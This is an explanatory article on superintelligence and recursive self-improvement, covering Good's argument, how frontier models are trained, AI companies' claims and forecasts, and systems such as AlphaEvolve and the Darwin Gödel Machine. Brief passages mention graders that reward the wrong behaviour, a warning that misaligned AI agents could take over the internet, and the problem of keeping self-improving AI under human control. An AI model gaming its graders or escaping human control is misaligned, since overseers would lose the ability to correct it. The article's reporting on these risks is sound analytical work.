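# Superintelligence and Self-Improving AI: The Companies' Claims and the Economists' Doubts

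## What superintelligence and recursive self-improvement mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. "Full" RSI needs no human researchers. Many people who expect superintelligence expect RSI to produce it. Several AI companies now report that their systems help build the next generation, and some of their leaders think the process could continue with little human help within a few years. Many economists doubt that it would go so fast, because research tends to get harder as it advances and because AI needs chips, data and electricity as well as ideas.

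The definition of superintelligence has changed little since Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This standard excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects. A system could meet it through deeper insight, but also through speed, copying and shared learning. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, asks readers to imagine the most capable person they know thinking sixty times faster, copying themselves instantly and sharing whatever each copy learns. Such a system might outperform every human organisation even if it were no cleverer than that person at any given moment.

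### Good's argument

The link between the two ideas comes from a British statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
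4. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer on the design, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quoted Good's passage, including the proviso, and used "the Singularity" to mean the point when minds greater than human take over from humans in driving progress and create still greater minds even faster.

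Most of the argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The explosion is doubtful, because a better designer may produce a successor that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", which the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) reproduces in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a claim about how research works, so it doesn't follow from the definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process and conclude that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder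 to find or if some necessary input runs short.

People also mean different things by the explosion itself. In ordinary use it is the hypothesised outcome in which each round of self-improvement comes faster than the last. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the mathematical extreme, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and give the name "self-sustaining acceleration" to a milder case: AI systems alone suffice to speed up AI progress, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other inputs from outside. (Compute is the field's word for computing power.)

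Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at design. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be unimpressive at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so it could in principle speed up well before any AI qualifies as superintelligent.

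### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than setting them by hand.

Engineers first gather training data, including text, code and images, then remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind to include. Earlier models now generate some of this data. In pretraining, the training program feeds the data through the network, which predicts each fragment of text from the fragments before it. When a prediction is poor, the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar and many facts, and has gained some ability to reason.

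In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Somebody has to invent the tasks and build the graders, and a poorly designed grader rewards the wrong behaviour. Evaluators then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and test it for dangerous behaviour. Their findings shape the plan for the next model.

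Much of the research happens in experiments around these stages. A full training run costs too much for trial and error, so researchers test an idea on small models first and try it on a large one only if it looks promising. Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, the other 90% went to training that did not directly affect the weights of any public product. A company therefore needs training compute to build a model, experiment compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any it uses to do research.

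Successful experiments add up to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its pretraining accuracy by a factor of 700.

AI researchers think of ideas, write code, launch experiments, find out why they crashed, interpret the results and choose what to try next. They do all of this at a computer, so an AI could in principle take over any of it, though experiments would still need chips and hours to run. Some of these tasks are easier to hand over than others. Tests show within minutes whether code works, whereas the value of a research direction may stay unclear for months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as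 making a finished model run faster, than with work that takes many, such as redesigning the basic layout of the network.

The word "self-improvement" can mislead, because a chatbot usually gets better when a person or machine changes the training recipe and trains a new model, not by rewriting itself mid-conversation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the loop as a property of the whole research system that generates, evaluates, trains and deploys successors. The paper's model includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity, and a long delay slows the loop no matter how capable the AI models are.

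### Three degrees of self-improvement

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for very different amounts of automation. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some apply it to any feedback from models to model-building, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to growth with no humans involved. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use the same terms for everything from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research. It sorted the work partly by how involved humans remain. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three degrees of human involvement.

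At the lowest degree, AI assists researchers, who choose the question, divide up the work and check each piece. The AI writes code, searches the literature or drafts an analysis. Its help can be slight or considerable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a first period, from 2023 to 2025, when its staff copied short snippets from chatbots into text editors, and a second when agents (AI systems that act through software tools) wrote and edited whole files.

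At a further degree, AI does whole projects under human direction. A person sets a goal, such as finding a cheaper way to train a certain kind of model, and the AI plans the experiments, runs them and reports back. People still decide which projects get compute and whether to believe the results.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the highest degree, at which AI builds its successor alone. Cunningham reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls this the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" version, in which the labs' productivity merely compounds. Anthropic uses the term RSI only for the maximalist version.

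Several authors have divided the long path from directed projects to full autonomy into stages. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose scheme Cunningham also quotes, defines hers by what would happen if the humans or the machines in a field disappeared. At "adequacy", the machines could barely keep the field going by themselves. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the field more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without the humans. On her scheme, an AI could be able to build its successor alone but much more slowly than a mixed team would. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, instead ranks systems by the human job they can do, from a "superhuman coder" to a "superhuman AI researcher" and on to superintelligence.

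None of these degrees determines the speed of progress. A laboratory whose AI can replace its researchers might keep the researchers anyway, out of caution or because regulation requires it. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that a loop can be nearly closed even with many people taking part, as long as they check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

### Three loops

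An AI system can contribute to better AI through software, through chips or through money, and the three routes run at different speeds.

The software loop works on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems doing research find a more efficient algorithm, which lets the same chips train a better model or run more copies of the existing one. Those better or more numerous systems then look for the next algorithm. Nobody has to build a factory, so each round takes only as long as the thinking, the experiments and the training run. People who talk about an intelligence explosion within months nearly always mean this loop.

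In the chip-design loop, AI helps to design processors that do more calculations per dollar or per watt. Laboratories use those processors to train stronger models, which help with the next design. History gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, thanks to innovation and economies of scale. But a fabrication plant has to make each new chip before anyone can use it, so each round takes much longer than a round of software improvement.

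In the third loop, better models earn more revenue, which the company spends on more chips to produce better models. 80,000 Hours illustrates the incentive with a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If it could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. This loop would work even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, because the revenue could come from customers using AI for accounting or customer service. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can operate across a whole economy or within one firm, and consider its effects within firms "self-evidently already occurring". Revenue also pays for experiments and data, so a strong revenue loop can relieve shortages that would otherwise stall the software loop.

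Much of the disagreement about timing arises because forecasters expect different loops to dominate. According to 80,000 Hours, those who expect the software loop to dominate tend to come from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they predict steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who emphasize chips and robots are typically economists, and they predict a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

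### Uplift, acceleration and two yardsticks

Reports about AI-assisted research often confuse uplift with acceleration. Uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, and it is usually much smaller than uplift.

For example, suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on some capability score, 5 from better methods and 5 from more training compute. New AI tools then let every researcher do twice as much work, an uplift of 2. The laboratory has no more chips for experiments than before, so the doubled effort yields only 40% more progress in methods, or 7 points a year. Training compute still adds 5, so the score now rises by 12 points a year instead of 10, an acceleration of 1.2. A company can therefore truthfully report that its staff get twice as much done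 while outsiders see its models improving only slightly faster than before.

Detecting acceleration requires a measure of capability that stays usable for years. A single benchmark rarely does, because early models fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and the scores are informative only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable. Progress is instead measured in points gained per year, and acceleration would appear as an increase in that rate. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

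METR's time horizon is a more tangible measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only a few minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for two hours on any job. Horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so acceleration would appear as a shorter doubling time. Cunningham and colleagues name the ECI and the time horizon as the two common measures of AI capability and warn that both have flaws.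 Both favour tasks with a clear mark of success, which much research lacks.

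## What the AI companies claim

AI companies make claims of very different strength about self-improvement:

1. AI speeds up the company's own work.
2. AI will soon do AI research itself, either under supervision or alone.
3. Superintelligence will follow.
4. It will follow fast, within months or a few years.

Anthropic and OpenAI have written at length about where self-improving AI leads. Both give figures for how much it has sped up their own work, but they are vaguer about what comes next. A company can have good evidence that its engineers get more done and still know little about when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will.

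### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its position on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that, given enough compute, the trend points to a system that can design and build its own successor unaided. Favaro and Clark write: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." They add that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

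Their argument depends on the difference between goals and methods. Staff can now give Claude a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. But Claude is still much worse than people at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, an ability that researchers call "research taste". Favaro and Clark offer two reasons why this might not hold the process back. First, they argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Second, they suspect that models will acquire taste as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

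The point about incremental work supports only the claim that AI can speed up a laboratory that people still run. To build its successor alone, an AI would probably also need taste, and Favaro and Clark themselves say the evidence that Claude is acquiring taste is narrow.

The report describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, because scaling up cannot produce good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark consider this unlikely, since every ability they can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. In the second, which is where they think "we're likely heading", AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends only on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient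 methods. Favaro and Clark call this plausible, but they put no date on it and admit they lack good intuitions about what such a world would be like. Even there, they expect most people's lives to change more slowly than the laboratory, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that Clark saw about a 30% chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

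Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger claim about the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. This need not contradict the June report's "We are not there yet," because the report uses the term for an AI that builds its successor alone, while Amodei used it for any process in which AI speeds up the building of AI.

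By November Amodei was using "full" recursive self-improvement to mean an AI working alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he said that present models cannot build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become "capable of it in the ...". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the full version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

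Amodei describes what lies beyond as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted twelve times in his long January 2026 essay. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. In this picture, superintelligence comes more from speed and copying than from deeper insight. The essay is much less cautious about timing than the June report. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

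### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has attached more dates to its claims. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. In the field, "takeoff" means the progression from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Altman described scientists' use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was not the same as an AI updating its own code without human help. He called the singularity gentle because he expected people to get used to each advance as it came.

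That October, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI followed with a blog post on 6 November. According to Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*, the company placed AI "80% of the way to an AI researcher" and expected it to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. OpenAI was "pretty confident" of more significant discoveries from 2028. It also conceded that its models were "spikey" and had serious weaknesses, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* points out. It did not explain the missing 20% in a way that would let an outsider check the figure.

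On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its "intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled person several days. The AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would also work under human supervision, so the company could meet that target without reaching full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, and says that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

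Over the same weekend, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, with a bolder forecast. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company strongly expects the present pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, with future systems increasingly able to "drive their own development". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the timing as "a few years" and says that Pachocki bases it on internal results. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI was advertising its acceleration while Pachocki hoped that the industry would slow down. The programmer Simon Willison remarked on his blog that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI", meaning that it had replaced artificial general intelligence as the company's favourite goal.

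OpenAI's *The jagged frontier*, the second instalment of *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, RSI began as soon as coding assistants saved AI researchers any time. OpenAI adds that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". In September, though, it called progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission (an aligned system is one that reliably acts as people intend). The two statements are compatible if OpenAI wants AI to contribute more and more to research without ever removing the researchers. It has not said at what point it would stop. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that humans would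 keep their advantage in generating ideas.

Altman returned to superintelligence on 30 November, in an essay with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his accompanying post, in which he wrote that "soon society will have to decide how much smarter than people" AI should become. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They treat superintelligence as something that OpenAI could build but might choose not to, and the closest they come to giving a date is Altman's "soon".

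### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said in September 2026 that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. This was a passing remark from one employee, so it carries much less weight than a report with figures and a definition, and the signs could be no more than faster coding.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter on "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. Most of the letter was about who should have it. Zuckerberg wanted to give everyone an assistant that serves their own aims, and he contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. Meta had by then hired Alexandr Wang,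 the founder of Scale AI, to lead its Superintelligence Labs. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) describes Meta as spending billions on the effort.

Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI group. In November 2025 Suleyman described its aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. He rejected a race to build an unlimited and highly autonomous system. AI that was superhuman only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Microsoft is using the word for a more modest goal than his.

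xAI founder Elon Musk has endorsed Amodei's description of the situation but has not offered his own. Musk's whole reply to the September essay was "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

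### How far each claim goes

The following table sorts these statements from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up our work | Yes, with figures; concedes that lines of code exaggerate the gain | Yes, with figures; expects overall progress to speed up less | Kilpatrick (Google) sees "early signs"; Zuckerberg (Meta) saw slow improvement |
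| AI will soon do the research | Could build its successor "in the near future"; not inevitable | Supervised AI researcher by March 2028; does not declare an intention to go further | Musk (xAI) agrees with Amodei |
| Superintelligence will follow | Plausible that AI will surpass people once it builds itself | Altman: close, but better never built than built without human control | Zuckerberg: in sight; Suleyman (Microsoft) wants a specialised kind |
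| It will follow fast | Only compute and the search for better methods would set the pace; no date | "Soon", but gently; no date | No date in the statements above |

The companies offer the least argument for the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. That step would require AI that is skilled at AI research to become skilled at nearly everything. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science but offers no measurements of this. Its evidence comes from programming and AI research, where a computer can often check the answer.

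An AI that could build itself might still improve slowly. If Favaro and Clark are right that it would progress as fast as compute allowed, a shortage of chips could slow it down.

### Predictions that have come due

In a much-quoted forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The forecast was wrong about the world's software as a whole. Amodei later claimed much less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI is writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which employ only a small fraction of the world's programmers.

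Amodei's forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, two months after his outer deadline, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reach the finished product. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and counts some automatically generated lines against Claude's share. Even at a company with strong reasons to use its own product, the prediction came roughly true, but late. It was also only about writing code, which is very different from deciding what to build.

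OpenAI's prediction that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 is harder to judge, because almost any new result would satisfy it. Five months earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights. An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 probably qualifies as a very small discovery. Claude agents designed and ran their own tests on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

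OpenAI says it built an automated research intern on schedule. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, measured the results and graded them. The definition is also lenient, because a system can meet it while people choose the tasks and steer the work. OpenAI found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, which are shorter than the several-day tasks in its definition. The announcement is better evidence that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI than that AI could replace an intern.

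Other forecasts remain open. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quotes a June 2025 article in which Amodei wrote that AI "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", or by June 2027. Anthropic's June report says that AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks at some point in 2027, if the trend holds. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Because all three forecasts say only what "could" happen, almost no outcome would prove them wrong. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is firmer, though OpenAI will again judge the result itself unless it lets someone else do the testing.

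None of the predictions here whose dates have passed were about superintelligence. The companies deserve some credit for predicting how quickly AI would take over programming, but that is weak evidence that they can predict what will happen once people no longer direct it.

### The objection from commercial interest

Companies that need enormous sums of money have an obvious reason to make such claims, because investors will pay more for shares if they believe a company's software will soon do its own research and then most other office work. Warnings can serve the same purpose, since saying that a product is too powerful to release also advertises its power. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Tom's Hardware raised the possibility of bluster after the June report, which came only weeks after Anthropic had described another of its models as too powerful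 for public release.

The timing supports the objection somewhat. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published *When AI builds itself* (Fortune, 2026). It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay on the dangers of self-improving AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions both Musk's support for a slower pace and the $20 billion xAI raised from investors to expand its infrastructure and AI development.

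The usual reply is that these companies are asking governments and rivals to slow them down, and have already delayed some of their own work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. A company interested only in its share price would not normally hold back products its customers pay for. Amodei also points out that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when this drew accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators.

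That last accusation persists. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. If he is right, a leading laboratory could profit from a slowdown even if it had asked for one sincerely.

The sacrifices have also been smaller than they sound. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects have continued at Anthropic during the delay, and UA.News reports that he expects them to recover some of the lost time. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of that lost computing power went to other models. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on superintelligence would bind no one as they stand, because the essay names neither a verifier nor a penalty,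 as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

Some companies publish unflattering figures, which is a better answer to the charge of hype. The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and much of his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses their internal data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than those forecasts imply. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he says, the company has not released anything as detailed.

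Commercial interest is a good reason to discount whatever a company defines, measures and grades for itself, but it matters less once outsiders can check. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. This finding supports the claim that AI speeds up the companies' work, but no one can yet offer outside support for the claim that superintelligence will follow.

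## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

AI systems help build their successors in five main ways: they search for faster programs, rewrite the software around a model, produce training material, run experiments and help design chips. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that all five follow much the same cycle. An AI proposes a change, a computer tests it, and the changes that score well become the starting point for the next round.

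Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires changes to the model's weights. Such changes produce a different model, which may be better at finding the next change. A better tool or a faster chip lets a model get more done but leaves the model itself unchanged.

| Mechanism | What the AI changes | Where the score comes from | Effect on the next model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | Code for training runs and data centres | Running and timing the code | Usually none, apart from the compute it frees |
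| Self-editing agents | Prompts, tools and memory | Benchmark tasks | None |
| AI-made training material | Practice problems, answers and graders | Checked answers, or tests of the trained model | Direct |
| Automated experiments | The training recipe | Tests of a small trained model | Direct, once a company adopts the recipe |
| Chip design | Circuits | Checks that the circuit works; its speed, power use and size | None, apart from the compute it frees |

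### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs by trial and error. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. A generator (the language model) alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results.

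One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Training involves multiplying enormous grids of numbers, and the chips do this in smaller pieces. The routine that does the multiplying, which engineers call a kernel, runs over and over, so a better way of dividing the work saves time on every pass. The change went from proposal to adoption roughly as follows:

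1. Engineers describe the goal in words, supply a working program to start from and write the evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for two Gemini models. The faster model, Flash, tries many ideas, while the stronger one, Pro, contributes more considered suggestions.
3. The models write altered programs, each with a different way of dividing the multiplication.
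4. The evaluator runs each program, rejects any that don't work and scores the others on speed.
5. The best programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats from the second step. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the selection also preserves some variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one kind of solution.
6. Engineers put the winning program into Gemini's training software.

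Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). These figures imply that the original kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve did in days work that takes experts weeks.

A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, so it doesn't make the next Gemini more capable unless Google uses the saved time for more training. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's larger saving, which comes from a rule for assigning jobs to machines and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google measured both savings itself. Program search can affect a model's weights, though, if the program being improved is part of the training method. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the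 training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

By then AlphaEvolve had gone from a pilot project to a regular part of Google's infrastructure. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the original announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Others have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of these matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests that the method does not depend on Google's models.

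AlphaEvolve automates the search for solutions, but it needs an evaluator to score them, and writing a good one may take people longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

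An agent's scaffolding is the software around its language model: the prompts, tools, memory and rules for breaking up a task. Language models are good at writing code, so an agent can improve its own scaffolding while the model stays fixed.

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

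The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts the tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because low-scoring agents sometimes have high-scoring descendants.

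After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Newer models have since nearly solved SWE-bench, so 50% is no longer impressive in itself. But Zhang and her colleagues got this gain without altering the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had learned, for example, to edit particular lines rather than whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

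Much of the gain did not depend on recursion. In a control experiment, the original agent did all the editing without being updated, and the score still reached 39%, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. So ordinary search accounted for 19 of the 30 percentage points gained, and letting the editor improve added the other 11.

The improved scaffolding also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of problems, while the original scaffolding solved 19%. A laboratory can therefore keep its scaffolding when it replaces the model, but improving the scaffolding won't produce a better model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model's weights set a ceiling that scaffolding alone can't raise. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the underlying model limits their system. They imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leave that for future work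 because training a model costs so much.

This method is unusually well suited to coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, while one that gets better at writing poetry does not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this limitation by letting the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new system did about as well as the original at coding and also improved at tasks where the original had mostly failed. Some of what it learned about improving agents, such as keeping a record of past results, carried over to a new subject. Its models were still frozen, and the paper does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

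Testing every new version is expensive. 虎嗅网's overview of the field, *递归自我改进* (2026), cites research in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. ELITE, a system from November 2026, reduces this cost by comparing the code of several new versions and merging their compatible improvements, without running each version on the benchmark. It raised an agent's score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long.

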